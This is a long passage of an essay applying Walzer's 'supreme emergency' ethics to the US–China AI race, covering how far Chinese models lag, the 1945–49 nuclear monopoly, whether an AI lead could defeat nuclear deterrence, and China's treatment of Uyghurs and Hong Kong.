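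A week later the British and American testing institutes supplied what was missing in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, but the best American models did so in about 20. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model at these tasks, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries.

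In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag as one to two months on the Artificial Analysis index of the time and four to five months on Epoch's index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

| Chinese model | Estimated lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|
| All leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 (Epoch AI) |
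| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 to 2 months or 4 to 5, depending on the index (scaling01) |

DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

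The figures in the table give the age of the American model that the Chinese one has matched. Scaling01 also forecasts how long China will need to match the current best American model, which is much less certain. If July's trends continue, Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forecast gap matters more to anyone who fears being overtaken, and in this case it is about twice as long as the gap based on models already matched.

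### Chips and customers

The United States leads China by more in computing power than in models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it is more than a year old. Bauschard cites counts in which the United States has over ten times as many data centres as China, though the sources define a data centre differently. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, so China would still have less AI at work even if its models were equally good.

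China does better at getting other people to use its models. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Many of the users are American. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese models. Some people fear hidden flaws or dependence. But a company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers, where Beijing can't switch it off.

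### What outsiders cannot see

Public tests leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their best models in July because they were unsure what the government would let them release. If so, the measured gap was smaller than the real one. A Chinese company could also hold a model back, which would have the opposite effect, but companies trying to win customers from better-known rivals probably have less reason to.

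A secret Chinese state project would also make the gap look larger than it is. The chips and electricity it needed would be hard to hide from satellites and suppliers. But a government could spread the work over many ordinary data centres, and a better algorithm would leave no such trace. Scientific journals may offer a clue, as they did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on uranium and guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish detailed papers about their methods. This is only modest evidence against a secret project, because a government could leave them alone and recruit other people.

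Counting only the chips inside China understates the computing power that Chinese companies use, because they also rent chips in other countries. But the models they build with rented chips make China look more self-sufficient than it is, since Washington can cut off some of that supply, as its November rule tries to do. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, spying and copying.

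Copying is the hardest to measure. Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused groups connected with the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not confirmed all the details. A model trained on another's answers may do well on familiar kinds of problems and badly on others, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's poor hacking results.

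Copying also helps a follower much more than it helps a leader, because a company in first place has nobody better to copy. So China's speed in catching up is weak evidence that it will overtake the United States. Chinese companies do original work too, as R1 showed, and they may put more effort into it if they lose access to American models. Qi expects the American crackdown on copying to have that effect.

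None of these tests measures how armies use AI. Reuters found in 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices repeatedly named DeepSeek. If China's forces are quicker than America's to put a second-best model to use, the military gap is smaller than the tests suggest and may even favour China for some tasks, but it is larger if American forces are quicker. The hacking tests are the closest public substitute for a measure of military use, and American models were well ahead on them in July.

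These uncertainties could easily shift an estimate by several months in either direction. But for China to be a year ahead, it would need a secret project far better than anything its companies have shown, built with fewer chips than the Americans have.

### How a Chinese lead would show

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* looks for a Chinese model that holds first place on a major leaderboard long enough to change people's perceptions. That would cause another panic, but the model could rank first because the test was chosen to suit it. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese model came first on unpublished problems set by several independent testers, including problems in hacking and AI research, and was still first after the next American releases. The strongest sign would be an important ability that no American model had, because China could not have copied it.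 Even this would show only that China had developed the ability first, not what it could or would do with its lead.

If the model were public, governments would know quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, and the first tests of K3 took one week. Mythos Preview stayed hidden for six weeks, and another private model could stay hidden for at least that long. A secret state project could stay hidden for much longer. After Sputnik, American intelligence took almost four years to get the number of Soviet missiles roughly right.

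A hawk could say that even six weeks is too long, if a lead in AI research grows as fast as some forecasters expect. But a claim that there is a hidden lead can't pass Walzer's test of close study, because it is consistent with any public test result. Someone could have made that claim in any month since 2023 without being proved wrong.

In 1957, January 2025 and July 2026, a rival did something impressive and many people took it to mean much more than it did. These are only three cases, and Americans have been complacent too. DW describes China as having once been up to five years behind, but Epoch has not found a gap of more than 14 months since 2023. People have mostly been right to warn that China was catching up, but so far wrong to announce that it had caught up. At the next such announcement, officials can wait for results on unpublished problems before they do anything drastic.

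## The American nuclear monopoly and the difference between losing first place and losing independence

If a Chinese model came first on every unpublished test and stayed there, the United States would have lost first place in AI, but it would still have its elections, its courts and its nuclear submarines. The loss would be a supreme emergency only if it meant, or soon led to, something far worse. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would, because he thinks Americans owe their freedom to being the strongest. We can check this assumption against the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons. People already use that monopoly as an analogy for superintelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The Soviet Union remained independent through those four years without atomic weapons of its own.

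### What defeat can cost

Walzer's list of what defeat can mean ranges from a loss of face to the murder of millions, but he doesn't say exactly where an emergency begins. The table lists a possible AI counterpart for each item, with an estimate of whether it would meet the seriousness condition by Walzer's standard and by Primoratz's stricter one.

| Cost of defeat | Possible counterpart after losing an AI race | Walzer | Primoratz |
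|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of face for the leaders | Chinese models top the rankings | No | No |
| A small change of territory | China takes some disputed islands | No | No |
| Heavy payments to the winner | American companies rent AI on Chinese terms | No | No |
| Political reconstruction | Beijing forces changes in American law | Probably not | No |
| Surrender of independence | Beijing decides who governs in Washington | Probably, if it lasts | No |
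| Exile or murder of millions | China expels or kills a conquered people | Yes | Yes |

In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer distinguishes a threat to a community's "prestige or honor" from a threat to its "ongoingness", meaning the continuation of its way of life from one generation to the next. He does not list primacy, but losing it is closest to a loss of prestige. Britain was the leading power for much of the 19th century. The United States had clearly overtaken it by 1945, but the British continued to elect their own governments.

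Britain was lucky that a friendly democracy replaced it. The Dutch had a harder time. Their republic led the world in trade and finance in the 17th century, fell behind in the 18th, and lost its independence after a French invasion in 1795. But Louis XIV had already overrun much of the country in 1672, when the Dutch were still near their peak. Britain later overtook the Dutch in trade, but the danger to their independence came from France, which had a much larger army next door.

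Primoratz thinks even the loss of independence does not justify killing civilians. He finds four thresholds in Walzer's writing: a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, the same fate for one people, and a threat to a political community's "survival and freedom". He rejects the threat to morality as unintelligible, because people go on making moral judgements even in concentration camps. He rejects the threat to "survival and freedom" as ambiguous. If it means only the loss of political independence, he considers that deplorable but far short of losing everything decent in life.

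Primoratz also ranks enslavement below extermination, since an enslaved people can still hope to be free one day. He places ethnic cleansing, which Walzer does not discuss, alongside extermination because a people driven from its land can hardly continue its common life. In *Terrorism is almost always morally unjustified* (2013), he admits that he cannot name any historical case that would pass his test. By this standard, even complete control by Beijing would not make a Chinese AI lead an emergency unless it threatened a people with extermination or expulsion.

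Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, gives a reason to set the threshold lower. He argues that Walzer values a community only because it matters so much to its members, and so rejects the criticism that Walzer cares more about communities than about people. A community shapes who its members are and gives them a moral world, so they have a highest-order interest in belonging to one that governs itself.

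If Reiner is right, a people could suffer a moral disaster without anyone being killed. This seems more plausible than Primoratz's view, at least when the loss of self-government is lasting. Primoratz's point about hope is also weaker if AI could make a conquest permanent. But Reiner's argument gives no reason to think that losing first place would be such a disaster. Danes and New Zealanders each have a common life to pass on, though neither people has ever expected its country to be the strongest in the world.

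### What the monopoly gained

The United States had a nuclear monopoly, but its arsenal was small. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine atomic bombs in July 1946 and 50 two years later. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together.

Even so, the bomb was useful. It allowed the United States to send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe. It may also have restrained Stalin during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, when Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western half of the city but did not shoot down the aircraft supplying it. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin also had other reasons to avoid war, including the loss of about 27 million Soviet people in the Second World War.

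Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviets tightened their hold on Poland, Hungary and Romania, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. By the autumn of 1949, communists had also won the civil war in China and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

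The Soviet Union kept its independence partly because the Americans could not have conquered it. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could therefore threaten to retaliate by invading Western Europe, even without a bomb.

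American restraint mattered as well. Truman did not want to start an atomic war, and persuading the public to start one against a recent ally would have been very hard. A Soviet leader could not have relied on this restraint, though, and Stalin did not. He said in public that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but within weeks of Hiroshima he had ordered a crash program to build one.

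### The case for using the monopoly while it lasted

Some people wanted the United States to act before the monopoly ended. General Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and threaten war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give in, but he was willing to risk war.

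Advocates of preventive war made the usual argument that a later war would be worse, and they thought the West could still win with tolerable losses. The Soviets did get the bomb, but the major war they feared never came, and the Harmon committee's findings suggest that an early war would have been long and terrible. In April 1950 Truman's advisers rejected a preventive attack, partly because they doubted it would succeed and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

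Truman's decision had bad consequences. Eastern Europe remained under Soviet control for another four decades, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the superpowers came close to the war that Russell had feared. Even someone who agrees with Truman can think the world was lucky to avoid that war.

A monopoly on advanced AI might not be as harmless as the American nuclear monopoly was. In 1949 the United States did not have enough bombs to dominate the Soviet Union, but by 1955 it had more than 2,000. If it had still been the only country with any, the Soviet Union would have depended almost entirely on American goodwill. Those who fear an AI lead think AI could make a comparable jump in months. The four years of nuclear monopoly show that a country can be behind in a technology that looks decisive and still keep its independence, but not what would happen if the gap grew much faster than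 the weaker side could respond.

### Walzer's argument about nuclear deterrence

Walzer's chapter on nuclear deterrence supports the claim that a rival's lead in advanced AI is a supreme emergency better than anything he writes about 1940. He argues that no nation should have to tolerate being put "at the mercy of a great power" by advances in technology. In an ordinary war, obeying the war convention may put a side at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage is "partial and relative", and the weaker side can compensate for it. Walzer calls the disadvantage "absolute" when a country without nuclear weapons faces an enemy willing to use them, because the country has no defence.

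This argument does not depend on the rival being another Nazi Germany. Walzer finds it highly plausible that Stalinism was a great evil, but he thinks deterrence would make sense without that judgement, because any state facing a nuclear adversary will want its own bomb. Someone applying his reasoning to AI could therefore skip the disputed evidence about the Chinese Communist Party's aims. They would need to show only that China was a great power willing to press its authority outwards and that its AI left other countries defenceless.

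But Walzer's response to this danger is deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind. He considers the threat immoral, because a government that makes it is ready to kill millions of civilians. He accepts it because the alternative is worse and because deterrence, while it works, hurts nobody. He doubts that people would accept it for long if it required them to kill. Bombing a laboratory differs from deterrence because it would kill people at once.

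His argument also justifies seeking a balance rather than first place, because a country that can retaliate is no longer at its rival's mercy, even if the rival has more weapons. And since he writes of "any nation", China could use the same argument to justify building whatever AI it needed to avoid being at the mercy of the United States.

Walzer doubts that anyone really believed the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", because he finds it hard to imagine that people preferred a nuclear holocaust to the expansion of Soviet power. Anyone who would accept a serious risk of human extinction to prevent Chinese domination needs to explain why that choice is more reasonable than the one in the slogan.

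Michael Walzer writes that supreme emergency has become "a permanent condition" in the nuclear age. He also calls mutual disarmament clearly preferable to deterrence and ends the chapter by insisting that governments look for ways out, even at some risk, so he does not seem to be inviting them to declare an emergency with no end. Mutual disarmament is difficult because it requires both countries to act, while either can adopt deterrence alone.

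### Whether an AI lead would be absolute

The United States already has the deterrent that Walzer accepts. A Chinese AI lead would put it at an absolute disadvantage only if the lead also defeated that deterrent. Guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast explain that deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after an attack. While nuclear powers have had this capability, they have struggled to impose their political preferences on one another.

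People who expect a decisive strategic advantage suggest four main ways around this:

- AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive mainly by hiding, so that the attacker could destroy them first.
- It might make missile defence far better and cheaper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.
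- It might disable the enemy's computers and communications. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told the Senate in 2025 that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike". He was describing an attack that would stop the victim from striking back through computers. Stopping its nuclear forces as well is a much larger claim.
- It might speed up research and industry so much that the leader soon had weapons a generation or more ahead of everyone else's.

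Aschenbrenner concludes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) similarly argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage only if two conditions held. First, the leap in military power would have to be extremely fast or sudden. If it were gradual, other states could build their own superintelligence and keep up, or see the danger in time to interfere. Second, the new AI would have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Showing that AI will advance quickly is therefore not enough.

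Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the second condition is. Suppose that a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an extraordinary 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even with a missile defence that stops 90% of the surviving weapons, the attacker would have about a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city. Against 1,000 weapons, that risk would be about 63%.

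The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads and China has several hundred, so falling equally far behind in AI would endanger China's deterrent more than America's.

The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others. A cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once, which makes it the most worrying of the four routes. But there are simple precautions against it. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

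Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way into computers kept off outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did reach such computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. But it only delayed Iran's program, whereas an attack on nuclear forces would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt.

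### Countermeasures and slow diffusion

James Fearon gives the fullest reply to Aschenbrenner in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that even a state without AGI could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems offline, or find other means of delivery, including smuggling a bomb into an enemy city in advance. Some of these countermeasures are horrifying, and the world would be more dangerous if states relied on them. But they would make invading a nuclear power very risky, however good the attacker's drones were.

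The attacker also could not test its whole plan without starting the war, though it could test a new sensor against its own submarines. Its leaders would have to risk their cities on a superintelligence's prediction that everything would work.

One could object that Fearon is judging superintelligence by human standards, and that something far cleverer than people might find a method nobody has thought of. He replies that if we may imagine any ability that physics allows, we can imagine unlimited threats and can't prepare for them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. His reply shows that an unlimited estimate of superintelligence's powers is a poor argument for building it first, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence could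 not defeat a deterrent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how large a lead in AI a country would need to dominate its rivals. If AI advanced through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The follower can also steal the leader's models. They report that people generally place AI companies at 2 or 3 on a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means being able to keep out the most determined states. They accept that an intelligence explosion might open a large gap anyway. But it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no government would have the advantage.

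Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these doubts into a table of payoffs, where the order matters more than the exact numbers. People who favour racing value the outcome for a country at 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back. On those figures a country should race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3, because even the winner might not get a decisive advantage, and the value of both racing to 1, because of the dangers. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival does. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation in much the same way and call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint, but only if it could check that the other was holding back too.

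Armies take time to learn to use new weapons, and rivals can adapt in the meantime, which is another reason to think that an AI lead would be partial. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have answered each other's drones with jamming and nets. He thinks AGI would give its owner real advantages, especially over countries unprepared for modern war, but the owner would still have to fight through well-prepared defences. He also thinks the failures of nuclear powers against opponents without nuclear weapons show that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not be enough to win everyday disputes, which fits the record of the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

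A slow change can still end a country's independence. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also helped European navies reach nations that had been safe from them. The example is a good reason not to dismiss an AI lead merely because it works through the economy, but a weaker reason to declare an emergency, since a threatened country has more time to respond to a change that takes decades.

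RAND's later work treats the disadvantage as something a country can reduce. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its own AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Walzer says such compensating steps are available when a disadvantage is partial.

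Even if an AI lead is only partial, the belief that it is absolute could cause a catastrophe. For *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on a crisis over AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a large advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack a rival because it wrongly believed that the rival was about to gain a disarming first strike. Rendall and colleagues also think that unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

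On present evidence, a Chinese lead in AI would probably put the United States at a partial disadvantage. The strongest reason to doubt this is that nobody knows what superintelligence could do to a command network. Countries without nuclear weapons could face a disadvantage much closer to absolute.

### Economic dependence

A country could keep its deterrent and still lose a great deal. For example, American companies and hospitals might come to rely on Chinese AI that runs on Chinese computers. They would then pay whatever the owners charged, and Beijing could threaten to cut them off.

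China has already used this kind of pressure. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and motors. Some carmakers had to pause production, and the United States soon negotiated. The United States can do the same, as it showed in June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

This sort of dependence is expensive and humiliating, and it gives governments a good reason to keep alternative suppliers. But Americans could respond by opening mines, building stockpiles and restricting their own exports. The closest item on Walzer's list is heavy payments. Dependence would be more serious if a country relied on a rival's AI to run its power stations or its army, because the rival could then threaten its survival as well as its income.

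### Coercion without conquest

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country against every threat. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because it risked catastrophe. Few people would believe that an American president would start a nuclear war over a tariff, or over a cyberattack that cut power to Ohio for a week. If China had much better AI, it might therefore be able to force concessions one at a time without ever giving the United States sufficient reason to retaliate.

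Strong countries have coerced weaker ones in this way before. In 1956 the United States made Britain abandon its invasion of Egypt by refusing to support the pound. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb, but this did not help it resist. The episode ended the prime minister's career and any belief that Britain was still a first-rank power, but Britain continued to govern itself.

Finland had a worse experience. After losing two wars to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, it gave up about a tenth of its territory, paid heavy reparations and resettled more than 400,000 people. For decades afterwards its politicians avoided offending Moscow. In 1961, after the Soviet government demanded military talks, the main challenger to Finland's president withdrew from the election. Finland had suffered several of the harms on Walzer's list and lost some of its independence. But Finns still held elections,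 ran their own courts and schools, and passed on their way of life. Poland, by contrast, had a flag and a seat at the United Nations, but Moscow decided what kind of government it could have.

The difference between Finland and Poland is a better guide to whether a country has lost its independence than the presence of foreign troops. A country is still independent if it can refuse a rival's demand and withstand the consequences, even severe ones, but not if the rival chooses its rulers. If AI allowed Beijing to do to the United States what Moscow did to Poland, Walzer's seriousness condition would probably be met. Treatment like Finland's would be a grave injury, but it would not end the country's common life.

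AI might also weaken a country from within. Fearon worries that it will help people run propaganda campaigns that destroy so much trust that a society can no longer act together. But he expects individuals and small groups, not just states, to run these campaigns, so a lead over China would not prevent them. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks suspicion of foreign AI propaganda would make them resist harder.

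### The loss of allies

The most likely victims of a Chinese AI lead are countries that have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection. If better AI made China's forces so strong that the United States would not risk fighting them, Taiwan could lose its self-government while life in America went on much as before. That threat might be a supreme emergency for Taiwan if it also met the imminence condition, but American leaders could not claim that their own country's survival was at stake.

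A state may defend another against invasion under the ordinary rules of war, and it may arm its allies long before an invasion.

However, losses like this can add up. Britain's emergency began when it lost France. The United States could lose its allies one by one as they decided it was safer to come to terms with Beijing, and the danger might not become obvious on any single day. Japan or South Korea might build nuclear weapons instead, which would protect their independence but give more governments the power to start a nuclear war. An America left alone would be poorer and much less influential, but it would have a nuclear deterrent, which Britain lacked in 1940. Its position would become as desperate as Britain's only if China's AI could overcome that deterrent too.

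## Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and today's China compared

Few Americans would fear for their country's survival if France had the best AI in the world, even AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. In his 2006 preface, Walzer observes that nobody ever imagined going to war over France's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's possible weapons seemed dangerous because of its regime. Fear of a Chinese AI lead also depends on how one judges China's regime, and Walzer's standard for the worst kind of regime is Nazi Germany.

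### What made Nazism the clearest case

Walzer calls Nazism "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". He describes it as an ideology and a practice of domination so murderous, and so degrading even to survivors, that nobody could calculate the consequences of its final victory. He doesn't argue for this, because he thinks the record of Nazi rule is enough. His account suggests four questions about any regime: what it wants, how it treats the people it already rules, whether it is attacking others now, and whether it has the power to get what it wants.

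Nazi Germany's aims and its treatment of people were closely connected. Hitler wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe and rule it according to a racial hierarchy, and his regime reached most of its victims through conquest. It murdered about six million Jews, of whom fewer than one in thirty came from Germany.

British leaders could not have known most of this in the summer of 1940, because the systematic murder of Europe's Jews began only in 1941. By 1940 the Nazis had killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians and started killing disabled people in Germany. Churchill's warning of an "age of barbaric violence" was partly a forecast, and what followed was worse than most people had imagined. So it would be a mistake to require that a regime has already done its worst before calling the threat a supreme emergency. But the British also had plain evidence of aggression, since Germany had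 invaded seven countries in ten months.

### Why Japan was different

Walzer contrasts Nazi Germany with Japan in the summer of 1945. Japan's rulers, he writes, were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion", so the Allies needed to defeat them but not to overthrow them. President Truman nevertheless demanded unconditional surrender. His advisers thought an invasion might cause up to a million more American casualties, and far more Japanese ones. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued that nobody in his position could have refused to use a weapon that might prevent those casualties.

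Walzer agrees that such a slaughter would have been a great evil, but he asks who was threatening it. The argument for Britain bombing cities in 1940 was that Germany would otherwise win and impose its tyranny, whereas the argument for dropping the atomic bomb in 1945 was that the United States would otherwise invade Japan and go on burning its cities. American aircraft had already killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo that March. The Americans could have offered milder terms, and Walzer thinks they owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation" before using the bomb.

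The war in China was a good reason for America to negotiate with Japan quickly, but not a reason to skip negotiating. Japanese troops were still fighting in China, so America could not stop all the slaughter on its own, and more people would have died there with every month of talks.

Arguments about AI can have the same flaw. Someone might argue that the United States must sabotage Chinese laboratories now or fight a much worse war later. If the United States would start that later war, then the threat of catastrophe comes from Washington, which could decide not to start it. The same applies to the danger that AI will escape human control, to the extent that American companies create that danger by racing.

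Walzer's phrase "more ordinary" is too mild for what Japan did in China, where its army massacred civilians in Nanjing and millions of people died. In June 1938 the Chinese government breached the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese advance. The flood probably killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians. Whether or not that was justified, the government believed its country was about to be destroyed. As the table shows, the same empire can be a mortal danger to one people and not to another.

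| | Germany facing Britain, 1940 | Japan facing China, 1937–38 | Japan facing the United States, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | A racial empire in Europe | Control of China | Keeping the emperor and avoiding occupation |
| Treatment of people under its rule | Persecution and the first mass killings | Massacres in captured cities | Brutal rule over what was left of its empire |
| Present aggression | Seven countries invaded in ten months | Full-scale invasion | Still holding conquests, but losing them |
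| Power to get what it wanted | Very great | Great | Almost none |

### What China's government does at home

The gravest evidence about China concerns Xinjiang, a region in the far west where Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, make up about 45% of the population. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), studied official Chinese documents and interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in detention facilities. It concluded that the government had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, and that allegations of torture were credible. It wrote that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity." It also found serious indications that officials had used coercion to enforce birth limits. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019.

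The repression has continued in other forms. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that some of the camps appear to have closed but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison. Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) puts the number of people prosecuted in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022 at more than 578,000, based on official data. A national "ethnic unity" law took full effect in July 2026, and critics say it codifies forced assimilation.

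Beijing rejects nearly all of this. In its account, separatists and extremists carried out thousands of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016, the camps were vocational training centres, and there have been no attacks since. According to WorldECR (2022), Beijing complained in its reply to the UN office of an assessment that "wantonly smears and slanders China". There was real violence, including attacks in other Chinese cities that killed scores of people. But a campaign against terrorism doesn't require officials to treat things like a long beard or declining to use a television as signs of extremism, as OHCHR found they did.

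Governments disagree about whether to call China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *China* (2026) lists eight parliaments and the US State Department as having recognised genocide, crimes against humanity or both. The United States still formally calls it genocide, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2026). OHCHR's conclusions do not use the word "genocide".

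The Genocide Convention lists five kinds of act that count as genocide if they are committed with intent to destroy a group. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect says China appears to be intentionally committing at least four against Uyghurs: preventing births, causing serious harm, imposing destructive conditions of life and transferring children to another group. The fifth is killing members of the group. China's defenders point out that the official count of Uyghurs rose from 10 million to 11.6 million between 2010 and 2020. This growth is good evidence against mass extermination but weak evidence against the charge of preventing births, because the birth rate collapsed only near the end of that decade.

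Walzer's seriousness condition mentions enslavement as well as massacre, and China is now accused of enslavement. *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations* reports that in January 2026 a group of UN experts said coercion in some of China's job programs was so severe that it might amount to enslavement as a crime against humanity. The experts do not speak for the UN as a whole, and China has called claims of forced labour "totally groundless". Xinjiang's plan for 2021 to 2025 projected 13.75 million "labour transfers", in which the state moves people into jobs, though not every transfer is forced and the same person may be transferred more than once. Even so, a people is in danger of losing its common life if it cannot safely refuse the work it is given, teach its children in its own language or practise its religion.

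China's treatment of people under its rule is among the worst of any major power today. It is much less murderous than Nazi Germany's was, but it resembles the end of a people's way of life that Walzer had in mind. The victims so far are people Beijing already governs. The danger to them comes from police, prisons and party officials, and an American lead in AI would do little by itself to free them.

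### What it wants abroad

Hong Kong is the best evidence of what Beijing does when it gains control of a free society. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the city's way of life would not change for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law, and the next year it cut the share of legislators directly elected by districts from half to less than a quarter. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) describes the result as a "repressive national security regime". Beijing says that it restored order after the violent protests of 2019 and that Hong Kong is an internal matter. There has been no massacre, and the city keeps its own currency and much of its commercial law, so its treatment is closer to Soviet control of Poland after 1945 than to the Nazi occupation of Poland.

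If China conquered Taiwan, the island would probably lose its self-government and might suffer worse. In August 2022 the Chinese government published a policy paper on Taiwan that dropped an earlier promise not to send troops or officials there after unification. The same month, China's ambassador to France said on television that the Taiwanese would need re-education.

Beijing's stated aims for the rest of the world are quite different. Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative of 2022 calls for respect for every country's sovereignty, and his Global Civilization Initiative of 2023 asks countries not to impose their values on others. China's AI governance initiative of 2023 applies the same ideas. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system, and that suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation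 for AI cooperation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai.

An order like this would protect governments from outside criticism of how they treat their own people. That would harm Uyghurs and dissidents everywhere, but it is nearly the opposite of a plan to rule foreign peoples. Beijing also breaks its own rule of non-interference. Human Rights Watch reports that some Uyghur emigrants who visited Xinjiang were pressured to inform on activists abroad. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect warns that digital tools, including AI, are extending such surveillance and intimidation beyond China's borders.

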